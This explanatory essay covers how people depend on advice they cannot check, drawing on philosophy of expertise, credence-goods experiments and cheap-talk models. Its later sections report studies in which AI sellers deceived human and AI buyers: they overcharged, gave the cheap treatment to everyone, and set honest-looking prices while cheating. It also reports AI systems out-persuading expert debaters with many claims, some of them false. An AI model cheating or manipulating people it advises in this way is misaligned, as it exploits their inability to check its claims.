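# High-stakes advice that its audience cannot check: why it creates dependence and what institutions can do

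## What does it mean to depend on a source one cannot check?

Uncheckable advice is advice that its recipients cannot feasibly test before they must act on it. Patients get such advice from surgeons, courts from expert witnesses, and investors from rating agencies. The source may be a person, a profession, a company that reports on its own technology, or an AI system, and the audience is whoever must decide whether to act. Philosophers call it epistemic dependence when people must rely on another's knowledge because they cannot assess the reasons themselves. The problem is much older than computers, but AI systems have made it more important because they can produce claims continuously, including claims in some fields that even experts cannot check.

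Suppose a woman comes to a hospital with abdominal pain. A surgeon looks at her scan and tells her that a swollen artery may burst within hours and that he wants to operate tonight. She cannot read the scan, and learning to read it would take years. She may die if he is right and she goes home, but if he is wrong and she agrees, she will have a major operation she did not need. Most people in her place would agree. Over the following months, the hospital gives her more advice she cannot check, such as to take a drug for life, have a repeat scan, or perhaps have another operation.

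Three conditions make her position hard. She cannot test the advice in the time she has, ignoring it may do her great harm, and more of it keeps coming. Removing any one of these conditions would make the problem easier. If the swelling were small and slow-growing and she had a year to decide, she could have another hospital read the scan and then see whether the artery had grown. If the advice concerned a harmless mole, she could ignore it and lose little even if the surgeon was right. And if this were the only medical question she would ever face, she and her family could put all their time and money into it.

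A steady stream of advice rules out that last approach, since every hour spent on one item leaves less time for the next. The audience is then limited by its checking capacity, which is how many claims of a given difficulty it can test for itself in the time it has. Suppose a hospital board receives twenty recommendations a week and can examine five. After a year, 780 are unexamined. Doubling the staff would let the board examine half of what it receives. If the recommendations become harder, it may manage only two or three a week, and if the source speeds up, the share it examines falls again, even though the board is no worse at the job. A board in that position needs a policy towards the source because it cannot check most of the claims individually.

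### Believing without the evidence

The standard philosophical account of this situation is John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He starts from a list of things he believes without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because of the carburettor, that his irregular heartbeat is of a particular harmless-sounding type. He can imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, even over a lifetime.

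Hardwig considers an expert A, who has evidence for a claim p, and a layperson B, who has none. By evidence he means anything that counts towards establishing that p is true. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, for instance because B knows that A has carried out the kind of inquiry that p requires. Hardwig holds that B then has a good reason to believe p, but that this reason is not evidence for p. He argues that it is not evidence because the case for p is no stronger after B learns of A's evidence, and because a chain of people who vouch for one another is sound only if somebody at the end of it has the evidence.

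B may not have done the inquiry, may not be competent to do it (and perhaps never could be), may be unable to assess the merits of what A found, and may not even understand it. All four are true of the woman in the hospital. Hardwig still counts a belief like hers as rational. He argues that people in any complex culture collectively know far more than any one of them could learn, so if such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew. This is a good argument against condemning all deference, that is, accepting a claim because of who makes it, without weighing the reasons. But it doesn't help distinguish well-placed deference from misplaced deference.

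He goes further and claims that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. The patient should not diagnose herself, even after reading up a little. She may raise objections, but only someone with the surgeon's training can judge them, and she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still looks sound to her. Asking other doctors about the surgeon is sensible, but it lengthens the chain of trust (B trusts C, who vouches for A) and leaves her as dependent as before.

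Hardwig allows one large exception. A layperson can rationally refuse to defer to an expert on the ground that the expert is biased, lying, covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure from the profession. These charges matter more from a layperson than from a fellow expert, who can test a biased colleague's arguments directly. Where experts disagree and nobody can rank them, he thinks the layperson must suspend belief or, if that is impossible, choose on some nonrational basis. Suspending belief does little to help the patient, because going home undecided is itself a choice.

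Experts are in the same position most of the time. Hardwig describes a physics experiment on short-lived "charmed" particles. The team measured some 300,000 events to isolate 47, and its three-and-a-half-page journal report had 99 authors. Many of the 99 would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper, and the theorists who would use the result could not have run the experiment.

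### Is the trust blind?

The main objection comes from Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*. He reads Hardwig as treating the layperson's trust as blind, a word Hardwig used in a later article, and thinks it need not be. A novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a claim may still have reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones, or better ones than a rival. If a stranger asserts a sophisticated theorem, a novice who knows no mathematics can still consider whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. If someone describes the passing cars while your eyes are shut, and you open them to find the speaker wearing a blindfold, you lose your grounds for believing the description without having to look at the cars. Goldman sorts such evidence into five kinds, from the arguments experts give to their track records.

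On the 1985 text, the two are closer than Goldman suggests, because Hardwig's formula already requires B to have good reasons for trusting A. But Hardwig also writes that someone who cannot see why an expert's reasons are good cannot determine whether that person is an expert at all, and can catch only the more obvious quacks. If B usually cannot tell whether A is an expert, then B usually lacks the good reasons that were supposed to make deferring rational. Hardwig falls back on the claim that even a lesser expert's opinion will be better than the layperson's own. That is plausible for surgeons but fails for a field that has no real knowledge to offer. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann's later chapter, *Experts*, gives the example of the phrenologist Franz Gall, who was never an expert because nobody can competently judge personality from the shape of a skull. A client therefore gained nothing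 by deferring to Gall or to a lesser phrenologist.

So Goldman's objection succeeds, but it offers only a modest alternative to blind trust. He does not say that novices always have R*, or that they get it easily. Deference is then as reasonable as the audience's evidence about the source, and the amount of evidence will vary widely from case to case.

A second objection is that B does have evidence for p. Anyone who hears a reliable surgeon say that an artery is about to burst should surely think a burst more likely. Hardwig replies in a footnote that if another expert produces evidence against p, only A's evidence weighs against it, and B's reasons add nothing. He also says that most of his conclusions hold as long as B's reasons depend on A's, whatever one calls them. That seems right, and whether B's reasons count as "evidence" makes little practical difference.

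Others worry about autonomy, since Kant made thinking for oneself a basic rule for avoiding error. Linda Zagzebski answers that a person who governs her own beliefs conscientiously will sometimes believe on authority as a result of her autonomy. Philosophers also disagree about how far deference should go. Grundmann holds that treating someone as an authority means accepting their judgments in their field regardless of one's other reasons. He notes that Jennifer Lackey instead regards experts as advisers, whose word carries great weight but should be considered alongside one's other reasons.

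### Statements that become checkable

Goldman also distinguishes between esoteric and exoteric statements. An esoteric statement belongs to the field of expertise, and a novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. An exoteric statement is one a novice may be able to check, either when the expert makes it or later. For the patient, the surgeon's reading of the scan is esoteric, but his remark that the operating theatre is free is exoteric, since she could walk down the corridor and look.

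A statement can move from one class to the other, because its class depends on what the audience can check at the time. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2001 an ordinary person could only guess whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will know. If a source repeatedly makes statements that nobody else can assess at the time, and they repeatedly turn out right, novices can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the source has some way of knowing that they lack.

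Goldman's sentence is false. NASA's *Five Millennium Catalog of Solar Eclipses* lists three solar eclipses for 2130, on 8 February, 4 August and 30 December. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because the people of Santa Fe will be able to see for themselves that there is no eclipse as easily as they could have seen one. A reader who consults the catalogue today can find the mistake more than a century earlier, but only by trusting NASA's calculations over Goldman's example, which adds another link to Hardwig's chain of authority.

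Many statements never become exoteric, or do so too late. Goldman points out that untrained people can see a repair work, as when an air conditioner runs again or a patient recovers. But he adds that the treated system must recover faster than untreated ones do, and a single patient cannot make that comparison. A woman who wakes up well after surgery does not know whether she would have died without it. Economists call a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards a credence good. If she instead refuses surgery and the artery bursts, the surgeon's prediction becomes exoteric too late to help her.

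### Four things to judge

"Can I trust the surgeon?" runs several questions together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists lies, deception, error and poor or misleading expression among the ways a speaker's word can let a hearer down, and these are different failures that call for different evidence. An audience may be unable to judge any of the following:

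- whether the source is competent
- whether the source is honest
- whether this particular claim is true
- whether the claim answers the question asked

Whether a source is competent, whether it is honest and whether its claim is true are separate questions, and evidence on one is weak evidence on the others. A skilled surgeon may recommend too many operations because he earns more with each one, and a phrenologist may have sincerely believed in a method that did not work. Even a competent and honest source can be wrong, while a quack who tells every patient to have surgery will be right about some of them. Hardwig grants that an expert can have good reasons to believe something false. A diploma is evidence of a surgeon's competence but not of how he is paid, and a declaration of interests does not make a patient's scan easier to read.

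The fourth item is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a patient asks whether she should have an operation, and the surgeon replies, correctly, that the artery will probably burst. If she is eighty-five, she may have wanted to know whether she was likely to survive the operation and live at home afterwards, and he has not told her. She knows better than he does what she was asking, which gives her an advantage in checking whether he answered it, but she loses that advantage if she cannot understand the answer.

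### Understanding and verifying

Failing to understand an argument is different from being unable to verify its conclusion. Goldman draws part of this distinction in a footnote. Some statements are esoteric because the novice does not know what they mean, usually because of their technical vocabulary. The novice understands other statements but still cannot assess them, such as "Your artery may burst tonight." Hardwig gives an example of the first kind, a physicist's statement that a quark is a fundamental particle. Hardwig does not know what a quark is, but he can confirm that the physicist has unsurpassed credentials, and he asks whether he then knows something that he does not understand.

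A person can also verify a conclusion without following the reasoning behind it. Someone who hears that 8,051 is 83 times 97 can check by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how the speaker found them. Sometimes there is no reasoning to follow. Grundmann cites the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who reached correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs of them. Grundmann thinks lay mathematicians should still have deferred to him because he was extremely reliable.

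The distinction matters because the usual response to a confused audience is to explain things more simply, which can help people understand advice without helping them verify it. A patient who has learned what an aneurysm is still cannot tell for herself whether she has one. Receiving correct answers does not teach people to check them either. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend and gets a true answer to whatever he asks. Max acquires many true beliefs about mathematics, but even after a thousand answers he is no better able to check the next one.

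Stanisław Lem imagined such a source in *Imaginary Magnitude*. His Golem XIV is a military supercomputer that loses interest in war and ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scientists. According to the invented foreword, most of what it says is unfit for general publication because it would be incomprehensible to anyone living or would require advanced specialist knowledge. Golem can put thoughts into words up to 400,000 times faster than a human, and it has to take care not to exceed what its listeners can follow. They have some evidence of its competence, since it has several times predicted the achievements of unknown young scientists. They have very little evidence of its honesty, and the instructions for newcomers, which appear on Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* page, warn that its intentions are largely unknown. They also can't be sure that the simplified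 lecture is what Golem meant to tell them, because Golem itself complains that it loses its message when it simplifies for them. The lecture hall eventually empties, but nothing terrible happens to those who stop coming, so in this respect they are better off than the patient.

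## Why can the audience not simply ignore the source?

Golem's listeners could walk out because they lost little by leaving, but the patient with the swollen artery may die if she ignores the advice. To see how much this difference matters, suppose that advice is right with probability p. Someone who follows it gains B if it is right and loses L if it is wrong, both measured relative to ignoring it. The average gain from following it is pB − (1 − p)L, so following the advice is better than ignoring it whenever pB exceeds (1 − p)L.

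Suppose a source is right nine times out of ten, and following correct advice brings the audience a gain of 10. If following wrong advice brings a loss of 50, the average gain is 9 and the average loss is 5, for a net gain of 4, so the audience should follow the source. If the loss is 100, the average loss rises to 10, and the audience does slightly better to ignore the source. The break-even point is a loss of 90.

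The patient's case differs because her B is so large. Suppose a timely operation benefits her by 100 and a needless one harms her by 50. She should then agree to surgery even if the surgeon is right only 40 per cent of the time, since the average gain of 40 is more than the average loss of 30. So the fact that people follow a source is weak evidence of how good it is, because they may follow it only because they have a great deal to lose.

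The audience doesn't know p, the probability that the source is right. If following correct advice gains 10 (B) and following wrong advice loses 100 (L), following the source is worthwhile only if p is above about 0.91. An audience that knows only that p is between 0.85 and 0.95 cannot tell from the model whether to follow or ignore the source.

### Better advice, fewer checkers

The audience might check some of the advice before acting. Suppose a check catches a share q of the errors and never rejects correct advice. If the audience would otherwise follow all the advice, a check is worth (1 − p)qL, where p is the chance that the advice is right and L is the loss avoided by catching an error. With L at 50 and q at 0.5, a check is worth 2.5 when p is 0.9 and 0.25 when p is 0.99. A checker who costs 1 per claim is worth employing in the first case but not in the second, so the audience has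 less reason to keep her as the source improves.

Real checkers also reject some correct advice. If a checker wrongly rejects one in twenty good claims, the audience loses about 0.45 per claim at p = 0.9, much less than the 2.5 she saves it. At p = 0.99, the audience loses about 0.5 and she saves it only 0.25, so it would be better off without her even if she charged nothing.

Dismissing the checker can be reasonable. The audience loses an average of 0.5 per claim to errors from an unchecked source at 0.99, compared with 2.5 to errors the checker misses when the source is at 0.9. The risk is that the source gets worse again. The checkers are often also the people who measure the source's reliability, p, so an audience that has dismissed them is relying on an old estimate. If p fell from 0.99 to 0.8, following the source would lose the audience an average of 2 per claim, and it might be a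 long time before anyone noticed.

The fall in the value of checking also depends on the stakes staying the same, but people tend to give a source bigger decisions as they come to trust it. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.99 while L rises from 50 to 500, the check is worth 2.5 again. An institution that looks only at the error rate when it decides how many checkers to keep will miss this. Checking can also make risky advice usable. In the earlier case where a mistake costs 100 and ignoring the advice is best, a check that catches half the errors cuts the average loss from 10 to 5, so following the advice that passes the check is worth 4.

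Competition raises the cost of ignoring the source. Suppose two firms receive the same advice, with p at 0.9, B at 10 and L at 100, so that following it loses 1 on average. If only one firm follows it, customers worth 2 move to whichever firm turns out to be right. The firm that follows wins those customers nine times out of ten, for an average gain of 1.6, which leaves it 0.6 ahead. The firm that ignores the advice loses 1.6 on average, more than the 1 it would lose by following too. Each firm therefore does better to follow the advice, whatever the other does, so both lose an average of 1 per decision when they could have lost nothing by both ignoring it. They can avoid this only if they agree not to follow the advice or an outsider stops them.

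Lack of practice also makes the source harder to ignore, though more slowly. The model's baseline is ignoring the source, which in practice means relying on one's own judgement. If that judgement gets worse from lack of use, as researchers have found among some doctors who work with AI, ignoring the source leads to worse results each year even if the source never improves. If the audience's own decisions become worth 5 less than they once were, it should follow the advice that loses 1 on average, because its own judgement would now lose 5. Checkers lose practice too. If q falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the check that was worth 2.5 is worth 1, which further weakens the case for keeping the checkers.

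### When claims arrive faster than checks

Suppose A claims arrive each week and the audience can check C of them. If A is larger than C, the audience checks only a share C/A of the claims, and the unchecked backlog after t weeks is (A − C)t, which grows without limit. The hospital board receives twenty recommendations a week and has time to check five, so its backlog grows by fifteen every week.

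The share of recommendations that the board has checked can fall too slowly for anyone to notice. Suppose the board can check five a week and had checked all of the first 1,000 before the source sped up to twenty a week. After a year it would still have checked 62 per cent of all the recommendations it had received, and after five years 37 per cent. This share would keep falling towards 25 per cent, the proportion of new recommendations the board can check, but it would look respectable in annual reports for quite a while. If the source also doubled its output every year, the board could check only about 3 per cent of the recommendations that arrived in the fourth year.

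The order in which the board checks claims affects whether it reaches them in time. If it checks them in order of arrival, a recommendation that arrives at the end of the first year waits behind 780 others, and the board reaches it three years later. By then the hospital has long since decided whether to act on it. The check may still show how often the source was right, but it comes too late to prevent the loss. If the board checks the newest claims first, it reaches some in time and never reaches the rest.

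It makes sense for a board to check the claims for which (1 − p)qL is largest, but it often learns what is at stake from the same source that makes the recommendation. A consultant who wants a proposal approved can call it routine or submit it with nineteen others. If he can guess which proposals the board won't check, he can mislead it about those and earn its trust by being accurate about the rest.

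### What a seller can do with the advantage

Economists came to the problem through medicine. Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, argued that the special economic problems of medical care could be explained as adaptations to uncertainty about who will fall ill and whether treatment will work. According to William Savedoff of the World Health Organization, the paper marked the creation of health economics as a discipline. *Uncertain Times* (Duke University Press, 2003), which reprints the paper, describes trust and morals as central to Arrow's account because they help balance the unequal relationship between patients and those who treat them. That fits the model above. If a patient cannot check a doctor's advice and thinks he cares only about his fee, she has reason to set p low, and many treatments that would have helped her will not take place.

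The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" in 1973. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) follows Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 survey of the field in using the term only when the buyer can see how well off she is afterwards, but not whether she got the treatment she needed. A driver whose car runs again doesn't know whether it needed a new gearbox or a new fuse, and may not know which one the garage fitted.

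The garage can cheat her in three ways. It can replace more than the car needs, which economists call overtreatment. It can do too little and leave her with a bill and a car that still does not run, which is undertreatment. Or it can do the right repair and bill her for a more expensive one, which is overcharging. She is likely to notice only undertreatment, because the other two leave her with a working car.

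Some evidence suggests that sellers do this outside the laboratory. Doctors in Japan often sell the drugs they prescribe, and Dulleck and colleagues cite work finding that their prescriptions responded to their profit margins even after allowing for patients' health. They also cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors' families may be healthier than average, so the Swiss figure is weaker evidence of needless surgery than it first appears.

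### What helped buyers in the laboratory

Field data of this kind cannot show which remedy works because too many things vary at once, so Dulleck and colleagues set up artificial markets with 936 students. Each group of eight had four sellers and four buyers, who traded over 16 rounds. A buyer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the seller knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. A fixed problem was worth 10 to the buyer. Sellers posted a price for each treatment in advance, between 1 and 11, and anyone who did not trade received 1.6.

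The experimenters switched four conditions on and off in every combination, which gave 16 versions of the market:

- liability: the seller had to fix the problem
- verifiability: the seller had to charge for the treatment actually given
- reputation: buyers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before
- competition: buyers could choose among the four sellers

With all four switched off, selfish traders should not trade. A selfish seller always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. The buyer expects this, and since the cheap treatment works half the time, it is worth 5 to her on average. She gets 1.6 if she stays out, so the highest whole-number price she will pay is 3. That price leaves the seller only 1, which is less than the 1.6 he also gets by staying out.

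In theory, either liability or verifiability fixes the market. Under liability, the buyer knows the seller will solve her problem, so she will pay up to 8. Under verifiability, the seller can win her trust through his prices. If he charges 6 for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one, he makes 4 on each and has no reason to give her the wrong one.

The students did not behave this way. In the results below, efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that a market achieved, with gains measured against what everyone would have had by staying out. Undertreatment is the share of big problems that got the cheap treatment, and a dash means the rules made that kind of cheating impossible.

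| Conditions switched on | Buyers who traded | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Buyer's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% | 1.00 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | – | 1.06 |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | – | 75% | 2.12 |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | 81% | – | – | 2.37 |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% | 62% | 0.75 |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% | 79% | 1.21 |
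| Competition and reputation | 85% | 14% | 64% | 62% | 0.94 |
| Competition and verifiability | 88% | 34% | 53% | – | 2.18 |
| Competition and liability | 99% | 92% | – | 70% | 4.56 |

Liability made most of the difference. Verifiability had no effect on its own, because only about 4 per cent of the posted price pairs gave the seller the same profit on both treatments. The most popular pair, 6 and 8, earned the seller 4 on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one, so he did better by undertreating. The pair looks fair because an honest seller and his buyer would each make 3 on average. Buyers could see which treatment they got, but they also needed to work out from the prices which treatment would earn the seller more.

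Competition lowered prices and attracted more buyers, but without liability or verifiability it did not make the market more efficient. Buyers paid less for a treatment that often failed. When no other condition was in force, reputation cut overcharging from 88 to 62 per cent but had little effect on undertreatment. Even in the market with none of these conditions, 27 per cent of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

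In every version without liability or verifiability, buyers earned less on average than the 1.6 they would have earned by ignoring the sellers. They were slow to learn this. In the markets without liability, competition or reputation, buyers whose problem a seller had just fixed traded again 57 per cent of the time, and those a seller had just undertreated still traded 32 per cent of the time. A buyer with a small problem learns nothing from good service, since the cheap treatment would have worked anyway.

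These buyers lost nothing by walking away. Suppose instead that a buyer would lose 10 if her problem went untreated, as she might with a burst artery. She would then pay up to 10 for the cheap treatment even if she were certain that the seller was cheating, because half the time it would prevent that loss and also bring her the benefit of 10. The highest price a cheat can charge thus rises from 3 to 10, although the treatment is the same. Not being able to ignore a source matters mainly because the audience's need raises the amount a dishonest source can take from it.

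In the experiment, liability cost nothing to enforce and never failed, because the computer had a record of each buyer's problem and did not let the seller undertreat her. In a real dispute, though, somebody has to establish that the seller failed, and for much medical or financial advice that is as hard as checking the advice was in the first place. Liability also left sellers in the experiment's competitive markets with less than they would have earned by staying out, so some of them might eventually have closed.

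### Taxis and garages

Field experiments give up some of this control to observe sellers who do not know they are being studied. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), by Loukas Balafoutas, Adrian Beck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, reports on taxi rides in Athens with passengers who differed in how much they seemed to know and earn. Drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the city on significantly longer detours. When passengers seemed not to know the local tariffs, the chance of a manipulated bill rose by about fifteen percentage points. Passengers' apparent income made no difference.

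A detour is overtreatment and a padded bill is overcharging, so the drivers apparently chose whichever fraud the passenger could not check. Undertreatment is rare because passengers can see whether they have reached their destination. Balafoutas (2013) concluded that information is the key. Here the missing information is easy to find, since a passenger can look up a route or a tariff in a minute, but a patient can't learn to read a scan in the time before an operation.

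Competition had more hopeful results among garages than in the laboratory. In *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, Rasch and Waibel (2015) used data from the German Automobile Association's regular tests of garages' reliability. They found that stronger competition lowered a garage's incentive to defraud customers, after allowing for its competence, finances and concern for its reputation. This may be because customers can sometimes see what the mechanic did, for instance by asking for the old part. In the student markets, too, competition raised efficiency from 16 to 34 per cent when buyers could verify the treatment, but did not raise it when they couldn't.

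### Markets with AI sellers

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran the same kind of market with people as buyers and an AI system, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the role of seller. Each market lasted one round, and buyers chose among four sellers. Erlei instructed the system to maximise the earnings of the person it played for. The buyers knew they were dealing with a language model. For comparison, Erlei ran the same market with human sellers.

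With no rules in force, 66 per cent of buyers went to a seller when the sellers were human, and between 44 and 50 per cent when they were AI. Buyers had good reason to avoid the AI sellers, which always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. Only 15 to 20 per cent of the human sellers chose to overcharge. A group of four buyers would have earned 6.4 in total by staying out. Groups earned 7.4 from human sellers and between −0.8 and 3.6 from AI sellers, depending on what extra data the model had received. Under liability, 77 or 78 per cent of buyers went to a seller, whether the sellers were human or AI.

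One version of the model had data on the choices of 300 human buyers and the prices they faced. Under verifiability, it charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. It earned 2 on either, so it had no reason to cheat. Buyers went to it as often as to human sellers, but it gave all of them the cheap treatment. Among human sellers, prices like these had been a fairly good sign of honest treatment, but the model set the same kind of prices without treating buyers honestly. Audiences that judge an AI source by signs that work for human sources could be misled in the same way.

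Sellers still earned more by using the model. With no rules in force, groups of four human sellers earned 3.2, while groups that had the model play for them earned between 5.2 and 10.0, although the market as a whole produced less. When Erlei let human sellers choose whether to hand over their decisions, a large majority did. This is some evidence for the competitive pressure described earlier, where a tool that is bad for buyers can spread because the sellers who adopt it earn more.

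A buyer might use her own AI system to deal with the seller. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both buyers and sellers. In single-round markets without rules, the AI buyers did not trade unless the sellers were told to maximise the joint payoff of buyer and seller. In 16-round markets where sellers were told to pursue their own interests, prices fell and nearly all the buyers traded from the fourth round on. The buyers seem to have chosen sellers by price alone. The sellers intended to undertreat almost every buyer with a big problem in both the first and last rounds, and the buyers did not punish them for it.

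Letting these buyers recognise individual sellers had no consistent effect. When the sellers had instructions to be selfish, a group of buyers earned 55 over the whole game if it could recognise them and 160 if it could not. When the sellers had no stated goal, a group earned 184 if it could recognise them and 103 if it could not. Staying out would have earned 102. Erlei and Meub contrast this with human buyers, saying that verifiability consistently helps them. In the 2011 data, it helped human buyers in competitive markets but made no difference when each buyer faced a single seller.

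The results of both studies depend heavily on how the researchers worded the instructions, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the studies do not measure how honest AI systems are in general. They do suggest that models can cheat without being explicitly told to. With no stated goal, GPT-5.1 cheated nearly as often as when it was told to be selfish, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a substantial tendency to cheat.

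Erlei also found that it helped to show buyers which goal each seller had chosen for the model. With no other rules in force, 80 per cent of buyers went to a seller, compared with 66 per cent when the goals were hidden. The market produced 74 per cent of the greatest possible income, compared with 52 per cent, and the share of buyers who chose a selfish model fell from 53 to 11 per cent. But the experimenter ensured that these disclosures were true. When a company tells its customers that its AI system puts them first, they usually cannot check the claim. Erlei notes that such statements may need some regulation behind them to be credible.

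### How much can a biased adviser say?

In game theory, cheap talk is advice that is free to give and that nobody can verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much of it a rational audience can believe when the adviser's goals differ slightly from its own. Their adviser has a preference about what the audience does but sells nothing.

The usual worked example can be illustrated with a surgeon advising a patient. Let the severity of her illness be a number t, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The patient wants an amount of treatment equal to t. The surgeon knows t and wants her to have t + b, where b is his bias. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the amount of treatment she chooses and the amount that person wants.

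Suppose that b is 0.05 and the surgeon sees a severity of 0.50. If she took his word for it, he would say 0.55. She knows this and would subtract 0.05, so he would do better to say 0.60, and she would then subtract more. He therefore cannot credibly report an exact number. He can still credibly make a vague statement, such as "moderate", that covers a range of severities, and she responds by choosing the middle of the range.

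For such statements to be believable, a surgeon whose patient lies exactly on the border between two ranges must not care which range he names. His preferred treatment, which is the border plus b, must then lie halfway between the middles of the two ranges. Each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest range has length d and there are N ranges, their lengths add up to Nd + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since d has to be positive, N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The most informative outcome, or equilibrium, uses the largest N that meets this condition.

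At b = 0.05 the expression is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the surgeon can credibly name only three. The borders between them are at about 0.133 and 0.467. He can be fairly exact about mild illness, because saying that the patient needs little treatment goes against his own preference, but "severe" covers more than half the scale. At a bias of 0.25 or more, he cannot credibly name even two ranges, so nothing he says is credible.

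The patient can also stop interpreting the surgeon's advice and let him decide. Her average loss from a blind guess is 1/12, or about 0.083. Listening to the three-way advice reduces it to about 0.016. If she lets him decide, she always gets 0.05 too much treatment, and her loss is 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, so this is much better for her than discounting his advice and deciding herself. Even at a bias of 0.25, where his advice is worthless, letting him decide is better for her than guessing. She should ignore him only if his bias is above about 0.29. In this model, a patient can therefore have good reason to depend completely on a surgeon even when she shouldn't believe his advice.

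The result rests on strong assumptions. The surgeon knows the severity exactly, and he and the patient talk only once. She knows how biased he is and in which direction, which real patients almost never know. She has no information of her own and nobody else to ask, and he faces neither guilt nor legal penalties for misleading her. There is also always another equilibrium in which he says nothing useful and she doesn't listen, and the model does not guarantee that they will avoid it.

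Relaxing these assumptions does not always help the audience. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gave the audience some imperfect information and showed that this might make the adviser's messages less informative. A patient who has read a little about aneurysms may therefore get less informative advice from her surgeon than one who has not. Verification changes the problem more. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older approach in which the audience can verify whatever the adviser claims, so he can withhold information but cannot lie. A patient who can verify claims in this way can ask to see the scan and draw her own conclusions if the surgeon refuses.

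## How far do people defer to AI advice, and how far should they?

In the cheap-talk model, the patient knows exactly how biased her surgeon is and discounts his advice by the right amount. People judge AI advice much less accurately. In experiments, they have followed wrong advice, sometimes against their own judgement, and rejected correct advice.

### Out-arguing the champions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, using models that included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants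 whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The AI beat them all, and the table gives the shift in agreement compared with the control group, and the AI's lead, both in percentage points.

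| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching took eight hours. Debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They gained about one point, which may have been chance. (Their row compares them only with the AI in the second experiment, so it doesn't line up exactly with the others.)

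In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21p more.

These effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. The AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. No one yet knows what happens to people who talk to a persuasive system every day.

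The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it said more. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent.

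Persuasiveness is a poor guide to accuracy. False claims persuaded people about as much as true ones, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false (a correlation of 0.05). They had little chance of doing better, because checking 37 claims at two minutes each would have taken 74 minutes and the conversation lasted 14.

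This isn't quite deference, because participants did not know who or what was writing to them and so cannot have agreed because of who it was. They found the reasons convincing without being able to test them. Policy questions also depend partly on values, so changing one's mind about a tax is not a mistake in the way that accepting a wrong diagnosis is. To measure deference, researchers have to tell people that the advice comes from an AI and see whether they follow it when it is wrong.

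### Following bad advice

*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports an experiment that paid participants according to their decisions. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, often at a cost to themselves and third parties. Most people had little experience of such systems at the time, so more experience or training might fix the problem.

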